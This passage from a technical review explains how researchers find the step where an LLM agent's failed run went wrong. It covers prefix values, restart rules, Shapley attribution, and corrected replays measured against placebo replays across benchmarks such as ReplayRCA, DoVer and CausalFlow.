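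Part of the difference is due to the shorter runs in Who&When Pro, since a random guess is also right more often there. Training explains another part of ReCast's result. On Who&When Pro, ReCast learned from other runs of the same benchmark and could pick up whatever traces the fault injection leaves, an advantage it didn't have on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Luna was not trained on either benchmark, so training cannot explain its drop from 63.6 percent, but differences in run length and tasks may still explain some of it.

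Experimental labels can nevertheless teach a judge something that transfers to other runs. The judge trained on AgenTracer's data found the labelled step in 37.3 percent of Who&When's automatically assembled runs without being told the correct answer to the task, well above the accuracy of guessing from a step's position alone. That training data combined planted faults with corrected replays of failed runs, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. To find out, one could train a separate judge on each kind of label and test both on natural failures, preferably ones where repeated reruns had established the effect of correcting each suspected step.

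## Rerunning an agent from the middle of a failed run

An experimenter can estimate how likely an agent was to succeed from a given point in a failed run by rebuilding the state after step t, letting the agent continue from there many times, and counting the successes. The experimenter corrects nothing and adds no hints. Every continuation starts from the same history and environment, so they differ only by chance. The experimenter doesn't have to decide beforehand which step was a mistake, and the task's own checker scores the results.

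### The chance of success after each step

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this probability the prefix value:

V(h_t) = P(Y = 1 | h_t, B − t steps left).

Here h_t is the history after t steps, including the result of step t, and B is the number of steps the agent may take in all. V(h_0) is the task's pass rate, the share of fresh runs that succeed. At the end of a failed run of T steps, V(h_T) is 0. The drop at step t is

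Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

Suppose that a shortened version of the refund run has four steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Opens the outdated policy | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Works out a refund of €30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Pays the €30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

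The agent can still succeed after step 2 because it sometimes checks for a newer policy before paying. The value after each step is also the value before the next one, so when we add the drops, the intermediate values cancel and leave V(h_0) − V(h_T) = 0.60 − 0. The drops on any failed run therefore add up to the task's pass rate, and each step's drop is its share of the loss. Step 2 accounts for 0.40 of the 0.60, or 67 percent. If the agent notices an earlier mistake, its chance of success rises, so the drop at that step is negative.

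A drop measures how much worse a step is than the average of what this agent does at that point. V(h_1) is the average success rate over everything the agent might do at step 2, weighted by how often it does each. Suppose it opens the current policy two-thirds of the time and then succeeds in 75 percent of continuations, and otherwise opens the outdated policy and succeeds in 15 percent. Then V(h_1) is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.55, and opening the outdated policy gives a drop of 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. Opening the outdated policy instead of the current one lowers the success rate by 0.60.

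A mistake the agent makes almost every time therefore causes almost no drop. If the agent opened the outdated policy in 95 percent of runs, V(h_1) would be 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.18, and the drop at step 2 would be only 0.03. Making the agent open the current policy would still raise its chance of success from 15 to 75 percent. Prefix values show where a run went worse than is usual for this agent, and a habitual mistake already lowers the chance of success before the run begins.

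This measure was in use before it was applied to agents. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for single tokens in a model's answer that sharply change the probability that the answer is correct. The developers then used these tokens as training data.

### Failed runs of two coding agents

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for mini-swe-agent, a minimal framework for repairing software, with the model Qwen3.6-27B. They ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps per run. It succeeded in 68 percent of the 1,200 runs, solving 77 tasks every time and 28 never. A failed run is informative only if the agent had a fair chance of success at the start, so they took failures from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times out of eight. They excluded runs that they could not rebuild exactly, which left 47 failed runs.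 They repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34 percent of its runs, and studied 60 of its failed runs.

This selection is sensible, but it leaves out most of the failures. The 21 tasks account for 84 of the stronger agent's 380 failed runs, or 22 percent. The 28 tasks that it never solved account for 224, or 59 percent. The agent had no chance of success on those tasks, so no one can locate a step where it lost that chance.

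Sampling every step thoroughly would take too many continuations, so the researchers concentrated on the steps where the chance of success seemed to change. They first ran eight continuations after every fifth step up to step 50 and after every tenth step beyond that. Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they sampled the midpoint and kept halving the interval to narrow the drop down to a single step. They then increased the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32. A complete curve took 331 continuations on average.

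They also looked for a point of no return, which they define as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence at each point tested. In practice this takes 24 continuations without a success. A run that has passed this point might still succeed one time in ten, so the name is somewhat too strong. All 47 runs had such a point.

Shen and colleagues count a loss as sudden (a "cliff") if the largest drop in the chance of success makes up at least half of all the drops combined, and as gradual ("erosion") otherwise. The stronger agent had 17 sudden and 30 gradual losses, and the weaker one had 20 sudden and 40 gradual. One sudden loss occurred on a task about subfigure spacing in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent read the relevant class at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different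 class, GridSpec, because it thought that class must handle the spacing, and none of the 32 continuations after that succeeded. In a gradual loss on the algebra library SymPy, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded after step 5. The chance of success gradually disappeared over the next twenty steps or so, while the agent pursued the idea that a function called cancel() was introducing invalid numbers.

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step, and it tends to come early. In the median run, it comes 28 percent of the way through for the stronger agent and 27 percent for the weaker one. In 35 of the 47 runs, it comes no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The decisive step is a read in 81 percent of runs, only slightly above the 75 percent of all steps that are reads. From the runs they examined closely, Shen and colleagues conclude that the agent usually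 adopts a wrong diagnosis at the decisive step.

*PAUSE* (2026) reports that when failed runs of another coding agent, OpenHands, were resumed from the last thought before the first edit to the source code, only 9 of 223 succeeded. This is consistent with the runs having gone wrong before that edit. But if many of the failures were on tasks that the agent could never solve, as in the pool of 380 above, the chance of success would have been close to zero from the start, and the low success rate would be little evidence of when runs go wrong.

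### How reliable a measured drop is

With 32 continuations on each side, each estimate has a standard error of up to 0.09, so noise can easily make the largest difference appear at the wrong step. Shen and colleagues tested this by simulating their procedure on the curves they had fitted. It found the exact decisive step in 28 percent of trials and came within three steps of it in 47 percent. It did better on sudden losses (39 percent exact) than on gradual ones (22 percent), which have several drops of similar size. These errors matter less for the general finding that agents lose their runs early than for any claim that a particular step was decisive.

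Some runs also had little chance of success from the start. The agent solved one task from the web framework Django in two of eight original runs, which qualified the task for the study. Yet the fitted curves for its three failed runs start at a 5 to 7 percent chance of success, and none of 24 later fresh runs succeeded. Two of the three count as sudden losses, although the chance of success could fall by at most about 6 percentage points in either.

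Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, made the same kind of measurement within solutions to mathematics problems, using 64 continuations after every token. They call a token a cliff if it lowers the estimated chance of a correct answer by clearly more than 0.10. They drew new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each incorrect solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school problems, 60 percent of the continuations from just before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23 percent from just after it.

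Drawing new continuations is important because a point chosen for its large estimated drop will usually show a smaller one when measured again. Shen and colleagues used 32 continuations to confirm a drop, but these included the eight they had used to find it, so their estimates of the largest drops are probably somewhat too high.

Some of the cliffs in the mathematics solutions cannot be real. For Qwen3-8B, 48 percent of them are tokens that the model had a more than 99 percent chance of writing. As with the agent that nearly always opens the outdated policy, a token that was nearly certain to be written can barely lower the chance of success, here by at most one percentage point. The measured drops at these tokens were at least 18 points, so they must be almost entirely due to chance. Ko and colleagues tested every token of 1,610 solutions, except where the chance of success had already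 stayed at zero for some time. With that many tests, some large drops will appear by accident.

### Judges compared with measured drops

Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, and asked each for the earliest mistake in every run. The 188 answers consisted of 162 labelled steps and 26 verdicts of no mistake. The researchers then estimated the chance of success just before and just after each labelled step, using at least 16 continuations from each point.

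For 66 percent of the judges' labels, the chance of success did not drop at the labeled step. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, and 43 named a step after the point of no return. In the Matplotlib run, the chance of success dropped at step 6, but three judges chose step 17, where the agent first writes out its wrong diagnosis in full. OpenAI o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. Results were similar for the weaker agent's runs, where 63 percent of labels showed no drop and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

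Sixteen continuations are too few to rule out a small drop at any one label, but they are usually enough to detect a large one. The estimated drop was 0.20 or more at only 9 of the 162 labels.

However, the figure of 7 in 188 makes the judges look worse than they are, because the decisive step is uncertain. In a run on the Requests library, both GPT-6 judges chose step 24, where the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained the problem. The measured drop came one step later, when the agent wrote a script to test that idea, so both answers count as misses. Each GPT-6 judge chose a step within three steps of the decisive one in 32 percent of runs. The steps they chose accounted for 7 percent of a run's total loss on average, compared with 1 percent for a step chosen at random.

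The judges were also told to find the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence available to the agent and that contributed to the failure, which need not be a step where the chance of success drops. If the agent makes the same mistake in nearly all continuations, the chance of success will not drop at that step even when a judge identifies the mistake correctly. Correcting the labelled steps might therefore still have helped, but the missing drops show that the labels rarely mark the place where an otherwise promising run turned bad.

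In mathematics too, the chance of success can drop at a point other than the visible error. Ko and colleagues describe a solution by Qwen3-4B in which the chance of success fell from 69 to 34 percent at one token and from 44 to 16 percent at another. Neither token was the miscalculated number. The chance of success rose to 80 percent once the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

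The judges also reported mistakes in successful runs, which is harder to defend because the prompt defines an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome, so a successful run contains none by definition. Shen and colleagues had mixed in ten successful runs without telling the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them, GPT-5.5 in four and OpenAI o3 in three. On the weaker agent's ten successful runs, both GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in every one.

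A human annotator with a background in software engineering flagged only one of the stronger agent's ten successful runs, but did not reliably locate the drops either. Of the annotator's 23 labels on failed runs, 10 came after the point of no return and 2 fell on the decisive step. Rarely flagging successful runs and finding where failed ones went wrong seem to be separate skills.

### Restarting a run instead of continuing it

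Prefix values can also help decide when to abandon a run. Let R(x, b) be the probability that a fresh run of task x succeeds within b steps. After step t, the chance of success is R(x, B − t) if the agent restarts and V(h_t) if it continues. In the refund example, if a fresh run would succeed 60 percent of the time in the remaining steps, restarting after step 2 raises the chance of success from 15 to 60 percent. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which restarting raises the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points.

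They used the recorded runs to estimate what different restart rules would achieve on the stronger agent's tasks:

| When to restart | Success on the failed runs (percent) | Success on a random run (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44 |
| At the measured restart point | 29 | 57 |
| At the largest drop | 26 | 56 |
| At the point of no return | 20 | 53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32 | 40 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 32 | 37 |
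| At GPT-5.5's label | 16 | 36 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 12 | 41 |
| Always after step 10 | 37 | 37 |

On a random run, restarting at the measured restart point adds 13 points, while restarting at a judge's label loses between 3 and 8. But on the failed runs alone, restarting at the labels of the two GPT-6 judges does slightly better than restarting at the measured point, partly because each of these judges flags 46 of the 47 failed runs, while only 30 have a measured restart point. The GPT-6 judges' labels lead to a loss overall because they also flag successful runs, which can fail when restarted.

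Shen and colleagues measured curves only for failed runs and assumed that the rules based on prefix values would never restart a run that was going to succeed, so these rules lose nothing to false alarms. In practice, the outcome of a live run is not yet known, and the chance of success can dip even in a run that recovers, as it did in the mathematics solution. The gain of 13 points is therefore optimistic, and the comparison with the GPT-6 judges mainly measures the effect of false alarms.

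To check the estimates, the researchers carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs with a restart point. Of these, 39 percent succeeded, compared with the predicted 45 percent. Continuing would have succeeded 26 percent of the time. The researchers made no real restarts from the points the judges had labeled.

For 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point is step 0, before the agent has done anything, so restarting is the same as continuing and any apparent advantage must be sampling error. In the published counts, 27 of the 104 restarts at step 0 succeeded (26 percent), close to the 27 percent estimated for continuing. For the other 17 runs, 66 of 136 restarts succeeded (49 percent), compared with an estimated 25 percent for continuing. Part of this gap exists because the rule picks points where the estimate for continuing happens to be low, but that selection probably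 doesn't explain all 24 points. Restarting does seem to help an agent that has gone wrong. For the weaker agent, which seldom succeeds within few steps, the estimated gain on a random run was only 5 points.

Using this in practice requires a way to recognise failing runs that takes little compute and doesn't stop good runs. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured the trade-off between catching failures and raising false alarms for a model that controls a simulated robot. They located points of no return by restoring saved simulator states and sampling continuations, and trained a predictor of failure on the model's internal activations. With a low alarm threshold, the predictor flagged 88 percent of failures before the point of no return, but it also flagged 64 percent of successful runs. With a high threshold, the figures were 33 and 14 percent.

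### Redrawing one step

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* is a software tool that restarts a recorded run at a chosen step. It offers five interventions:

- drawing the action again from the same model with the same history;
- forcing a particular action;
- replacing the tool's result;
- editing the history;
- switching to a different model from that step on.

After any of these, the agent makes all later decisions itself. The tool repeats the procedure many times and reports the distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals.

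Shah assigns blame using only the redraw, which changes nothing except the agent's random sampling. Redrawing step k keeps the earlier steps as recorded and has the agent choose step k again. The agent also chooses every later step again, since the history has changed. The success rate after redrawing step k is therefore V(h_{k−1}), the chance of success just before that step.

In the refund example, redrawing steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives success rates of 0.60, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10. The recorded run failed, so it counts as a success rate of 0, and each of these rates is also the effect of that redraw. Step 1 did almost no harm, but redrawing it has the largest effect because the agent gets another chance to open the right policy at step 2. The four effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the 0.60 chance of success that the run had to lose.

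Shah recognises that the size of these effects cannot identify the step at fault, so the tool picks the latest step whose redraw has an effect distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. This choice works well if a single step reduces the chance of success to zero, because redrawing any later step has no effect.

The rule works less well in the refund example. With 100 continuations per step, redrawing step 4, the payment, would succeed about ten times, which is a clear enough effect for the rule to pick that step. But the chance of success fell by only 0.10 there, compared with 0.40 at step 2. Shah also considers it a category error to blame a step like the payment.

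The step the rule picks also depends on the number of continuations. With only ten per step, redrawing step 3 or step 4 would succeed once or twice, and the confidence interval for the effect would usually include zero, so the rule would probably pick step 2. Running more continuations would move the choice away from step 2, even though that step did most of the damage.

Subtracting each success rate from the one before it avoids both problems and needs almost no extra continuations. Redrawing step 2 gives a success rate of 0.55 and redrawing step 3 gives 0.15, so the agent's original action at step 2 lowered the rate by 0.40. The placebo replay that Canale and Soulis use as a control, applied at step 2, repeats the agent's own action and lets it continue, which gives V(h_2). The drop at a step is therefore the success rate from redrawing the action minus the rate from repeating it.

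The point of commitment is still useful for identifying when the agent lost its last measurable chance of success. This is close to TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. However, the point of commitment does not show where the agent lost most of its chance of success.

### Failures that take two mistakes

Differences between prefix values also have a weakness when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the refund agent drafts a refund and then reviews it. It drafts a wrong amount 30 percent of the time and, independently, reviews carelessly 30 percent of the time. The refund is wrong only if both happen, so a fresh run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

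One failed run contained both a wrong draft and a careless review. The chance of success was 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the draft, and 0 after the review. The drops are 0.21 and 0.70, so the review receives 77 percent of the blame. But the two mistakes contributed in exactly the same way, and the review's share is larger only because the review came later.

Measuring each step separately does not help. If the experimenter keeps the careless review and redraws the draft, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, and it falls by the same amount if the experimenter keeps the draft and redraws the review. The two effects of 0.7 add up to 1.4, which is more than the 0.91 drop from redrawing both steps.

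Shah resolves this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The calculation starts with both steps redrawn and fixes them one at a time at what actually happened:

| Order in which the steps are fixed | Increase in failure from the draft | Increase in failure from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, then review | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
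| Review, then draft | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Each mistake receives 0.455, half of the full 0.91. Prefix values use only the order in which the steps occurred, shown in the first row of the table. On a simulated run with this structure, *Causal Agent Replay* estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that did not contribute to the failure.

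The number of possible orders grows very quickly as runs get longer, so the software samples them at random. A more basic problem is that the second row requires fixing the review while redrawing the draft. This is harmless in the simulation because the two steps are independent, but a real agent chose its recorded review after reading the recorded draft. If the new draft has the right amount, a recorded action such as "approve the refund of €30" may no longer make sense, and we would learn little about how the agent works by forcing it.

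In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that Shah has validated these methods only on synthetic models with known answers. These tests show that the software computes correctly when steps behave as the model assumes, but not that it finds the right step in a real agent's run.

### What happened at the step

A drop shows the step where an agent lost its chance of success, but not which part of that step was responsible. At step 6 of the Matplotlib run, the agent wrote the thought that GridSpec must handle the spacing, ran a search, received the results, and used one of its remaining steps. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the thought, since the search itself was harmless. That is plausible, but the search results might have misled the agent even without that thought.

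Every continuation from after step 6 contains both the thought and the search results, so running more of them would measure the drop more precisely but wouldn't separate the effects of the two. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should continue the agent from the same state with only that thing changed. Here that could mean keeping the search results and removing the thought.

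The same uncertainty affects gradual losses. In the SymPy run, the agent's chance of success may have fallen gradually because the agent never questioned its wrong idea about cancel(), or because each later step did some harm of its own. Removing the idea from the history after step 20 should restore much of the lost chance in the first case, but much less in the second.

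## Correcting one step and rerunning

Continuing a run unchanged shows where an agent lost its chance of success, but not what it should have done instead. To test a possible correction, an experimenter restores the run to just before the suspected step, replaces the agent's action, and lets the agent continue on its own. The replacement can also be a message from one agent to another, or a new plan. In the refund run, the experimenter might replace the order lookup at step 5 with opening the current policy. If the customer then gets €20, the diagnosis looks confirmed.

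If an agent succeeds after one step is corrected, that step may not have caused the original failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. Most early experiments of this kind did not measure how often that happens.

### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *DoVer* after finding many of the Who&When labels doubtful. They worked mainly with Magentic-One, the team of agents led by an orchestrator. A language model first divides the log of a failed run into trials, each with a plan and the steps that carried it out. For each trial, it identifies a suspected step, gives a reason, and writes a correction, either a new plan or a new instruction from the orchestrator to another agent. The software then restores the saved state, inserts the correction, and runs the system from there three times.

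In one task, the agents had to find a NASA picture from the first week of August 2015, identify the city in it, and name the architects of a Chicago building named after the same person as the city. The web-browsing agent scrolled through the picture archive without finding the picture. The correction was an instruction to search those dates for "city lights" or "horizon". The system then found the city of Marquette, the Marquette Building and its architects, Holabird & Roche.

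Ma and colleagues sort each diagnosis by what happens in the three reruns:

- It is supported if at least two reruns succeed.
- It is partly supported if fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the correction and reach at least one more milestone, out of a list of up to five.
- It is refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two reruns without making that much progress.
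- Otherwise it is undecided, usually because the agents did not do what the correction told them to do.

The tasks came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks of questions that require research on the web.

| Tasks | Trials corrected | Reruns that succeeded (percent) | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
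| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 17.6 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

The paper summarises this as turning 18 to 28 percent of failed trials into successes. These percentages are shares of reruns, and failed tasks had an average of 2.5 to 4 corrected reruns each, so they do not show what share of failed tasks a correction could fix.

Just over half of the 234 diagnoses remained undecided. In one case the correction required the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. Ma and colleagues then added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer solved three previously undecided tasks. The diagnoses in such cases may have been right.

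A refuted diagnosis can also be correct. A diagnosis counts as refuted when the reruns fail, which can happen because the proposed correction was poor or because the agent carried out a good correction and then made another mistake. One refuted diagnosis was plainly wrong, however, since it blamed the agent for failing to find a file that it had already opened.

### Successes that a useless correction would get

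DoVer's experiments include no reruns from the same state without a correction. Suppose an agent has a 27.7 percent chance of recovering unaided, the rate measured at random steps in the simulated back office. A correction with no effect at all would then count as supported with probability

3 × 0.277² × 0.723 + 0.277³ ≈ 0.19.

That is more than the 15 to 16 percent of diagnoses that DoVer supported on the two harder sets of tasks. The real rate of recovery on those tasks was probably much lower, because Magentic-One had solved only 2 of 28 and 3 of 29 of them in its first runs. But it had solved 19 of 45 on the easiest level, so unaided recovery could account for a good part of the 27.5 percent.

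This doubt is greatest for DoVer's best result, which came from a set of 2,400 mathematics problems and a different team of agents. There, 49.0 percent of the corrected reruns succeeded, but the team had solved 91 percent of the problems at the first attempt. The ones it failed were presumably harder than average, yet it might have solved many of them on a second try without any correction.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a looser test. For every step of a failed run before the final answer, a language model proposes three replacements, and the step counts as responsible if any of the three leads to success:

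CRS(s_i) = max over k = 1, 2, 3 of 1[the run succeeds with replacement k at step i].

CRS stands for causal responsibility score, and the bracket is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Taking the maximum makes false positives more likely. A run with ten candidate steps gets 30 tries. If each try had a 5 percent chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the step, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 percent of runs, and some step would be declared responsible.

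CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7 percent) on four benchmarks. Only the 201 repairs on programming tasks were confirmed by running the changed program. For the other 354, on mathematics and web research, a language model predicted whether the changed run would have succeeded. These predictions may often be right, but rerunning was meant to replace such guesswork.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also patches a suspected step and replays the run, then uses the result to refine the attribution. As Canale and Soulis point out, neither REFLECT nor CausalFlow compares the correction with a replay of the agent's original action at the same step. AgenTracer, which uses replays to produce labels, doesn't make this comparison either.

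### What reruns do without a correction

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures recur or disappear when nobody corrects them. They ran three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) on 200 web tasks each, all with the same model at temperature zero, and collected 536 failures. Annotators marked the step where each failure began.

The researchers then repeated each failed run three times in each of two ways. A full rerun started the task again from the beginning. A controlled replay used their software, SymTrace, which restarts the system but intercepts its calls to the model and to tools. Before the marked step, SymTrace checks that each request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded answer. From the marked step on, everything runs live.

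A language model compared the runs and judged that the same failure recurred in 67.97 percent of full reruns and 80.78 percent of replays. Most replays could hold little fixed, because 71 percent of the failures began after only two or three recorded events. In those cases, replaying raised the recurrence rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 26 points when the replay preserved nine or more events.

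Nearly a third of full reruns avoided the recorded failure, but full reruns repaired only 6.90 percent of the failures, even with up to three attempts per task. Most of the reruns that avoided the recorded failure must therefore have failed in some other way. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the pages it extracted did not contain the observations. An unguided rerun didn't find them either, but it estimated 30 percent from general weather patterns, and the checker accepted the answer.

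The main experiment compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15 |
| Full rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90 |
| Full rerun with a request to reflect on the earlier answer | up to 3 | 4.29 |
| Full rerun with generic criticism | up to 3 | 3.73 |
| General instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73 |
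| General instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31 |

The targeted method uses fixed rules to detect four kinds of symptom: a violated task requirement, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and an action that doesn't fit the plan. If a language model confirms the symptom, SymTrace replays the run up to the step where it appears and adds an instruction that names the symptom and cites the evidence in the log. Neither the rules nor the model has access to the correct answer.

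The other methods achieved so little that chance is unlikely to explain the 20.15 percent. The random-step condition used the same tasks, systems, model, temperature and checker as the targeted method, and also allowed a single replay. But it acted at a different step, and its instruction only told the agent to check the requirements again and correct any problem. The 16-point gap between the two may come from choosing the right step, giving a more specific instruction, or both, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. To separate these effects, they would have needed to test the general instruction at the suspicious step and the specific instruction at a random one. They also did not measure how often a replay from the suspicious step succeeds without any instruction.

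The figure for full reruns may also be too low. Since 499 failures remained unrepaired after three attempts each, there were at least 1,534 attempts, but the published counts show only 1,021 calls to the model. Either the software failed to count some calls, or many attempts ended before the model had done anything. If many attempts ended that early, working reruns would have repaired more than 6.90 percent of the failures.

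### A placebo for every correction

ReplayRCA, the benchmark built on the simulated back office, supplies the missing control. A model that acts as diagnoser reads the whole log of a failed run and is told that it failed, but not why. It has to name one step t and one replacement action a′. The software restores the exact state before step t, executes a′, and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the action a_t that the agent originally took, which is the placebo replay. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

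ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t), with k = 5.

Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Both sets of continuations go through the same restoring and restarting, so the difference removes any effect of those steps, along with the agent's chance of recovering on its own.

The agent's chance of recovering without a correction depends heavily on which step is replayed. Across all diagnoses, placebo replays, which repeat the original action, succeeded 19 percent of the time when the chosen step was in the first quarter of the run and 2 percent of the time when it was in the third. A fixed allowance for luck would therefore favour diagnosers that choose early steps. For example, 47.7 percent of continuations succeeded after Claude Fable 5.1's corrections and 45.5 percent after Claude Opus 5.5's. But placebo replays succeeded 11.6 percent of the time at Fable's chosen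 steps and 2.6 percent at Opus's. Subtracting these placebo rates gives Opus the higher score, 42.9 points to 36.1.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures they had selected as stable. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of +51.3 points (95 percent interval from 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with +32.3. Repeating the agent's own action at random steps had succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, but its causal repair was −0.6 points, close to the zero expected from a diagnosis with no content.

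The ranking of the models is mostly undetermined. None of the 78 pairwise differences among the thirteen models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74 percent of them and scored 33.5 points instead of 37.1. Anthropic's models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

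There is firmer evidence that a diagnoser does worse here by always blaming the last step, although that rule could do well on some labelled benchmarks. Canale and Soulis required GPT-6.1 Sol to make its correction at the last step but let it choose the action. Its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points, a loss of 17.1 (95 percent interval from 6 to 28). When models chose the last step themselves, their corrections succeeded 90 percent of the time, mainly in runs where only one final action was missing.

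How often a model agreed with other diagnosers did not reliably predict how well it repaired runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at picking the step that most of the other models picked, but eighth at repairing runs. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43.

In this test, models diagnose runs already known to have failed. In a second test, a supervising model follows a run in progress, its outcome still unknown, and can replace one action just before the agent does something irreversible. On the 62 failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions scored 30.6 points, 14.5 fewer than its diagnoses with hindsight. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them. Sol tended to intervene early, and 81 percent of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still has to make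 the decision itself and may repeat its mistake.

### One run and thirteen diagnoses

The models' answers differed most on a run in which a customer was owed compensation for several late orders. The agent paid the last refund at step 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The only error the checker reported was that the e-mail was missing or incomplete.

| Correction | Models | Step | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
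|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different e-mail | 7 | 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different e-mail | 2 | 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up one of the orders | 2 | 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order | 1 | 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Seven models replaced the faulty e-mail and gained 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the step before it and lost 60. It mistook the last refund, which was correct, for an error and increased the amount. The agent cannot take money back, so no continuation could succeed. Without the placebo, this diagnosis would have scored zero, the same as a harmless one. The placebo shows that the agent would have completed the run three times out of five without the change.

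The placebo's success rate falls from 3 in 5 at step 42 to 1 in 5 at step 43. The action repeated at step 42 is a correct refund, and the agent then writes a new e-mail and often gets it right. At step 43 the repeated action is the faulty e-mail, so the agent succeeds only if it notices the error and sends another. These two rates are estimates of the prefix values after steps 42 and 43, and the drop between them again suggests that the e-mail caused the failure.

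However, five continuations are very few for such comparisons. If the true rate were 40 percent at both steps, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in six. The benchmark's averages over 62 failures are much more reliable than its result for any single failure.

### Repairs that do not reveal the cause

A large causal repair shows that the correction helped this agent from this state, but the corrected step may not be where the problem began. ReplayRCA would give full credit for any working repair of the refund run, whether at step 5, at step 40 or at step 12, where the agent did nothing wrong. Canale and Soulis argue that this standard is right for an operator who wants a working correction, but that a study of why agents fail also needs labels.

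We learn more about what the agent lacked from a correction that makes it read something it skipped than from one that redoes the faulty operation directly. If we enter €20 at step 40, we learn only that the right amount would have passed the checker, which we already knew. If we open the policy at step 5, the agent still has to find the rate and work out the amount, so success shows that it can apply the policy once it has read it. In ReplayRCA, the 419 corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped had an average repair of 41.1 points, similar to the 46.5 points for the 373 that redid the operation.

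A correction can also reveal the answer to the agent. DoVer and CausalFlow both give the model that writes corrections the true answer to the task, with an instruction not to reveal it. Bonagiri and colleagues measured the effect of this by withholding the answer. On a set of hard search questions, the share of proposed replacements that led to success fell from 62.6 to 41.4 percent, although this comparison covers only 21 failed runs. On medical questions it fell by 6 percentage points, and on mathematics and programming it did not fall. Knowing the answer seems to help most where nothing else constrains the correction. In a search task, the model can steer the agent towards the right page without stating what is on it.

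ReplayRCA withholds the answer from the diagnoser and deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so the diagnoser cannot simply write the agent a note. But a capable diagnoser can work out the answer itself and put it in the replacement action. In the example run, Grok 4.7 put a total of €259.40 in the subject line of its e-mail. The placebo replay doesn't correct for this, because it contains no new information. The score therefore reflects both finding the right step and doing the agent's work at that step.

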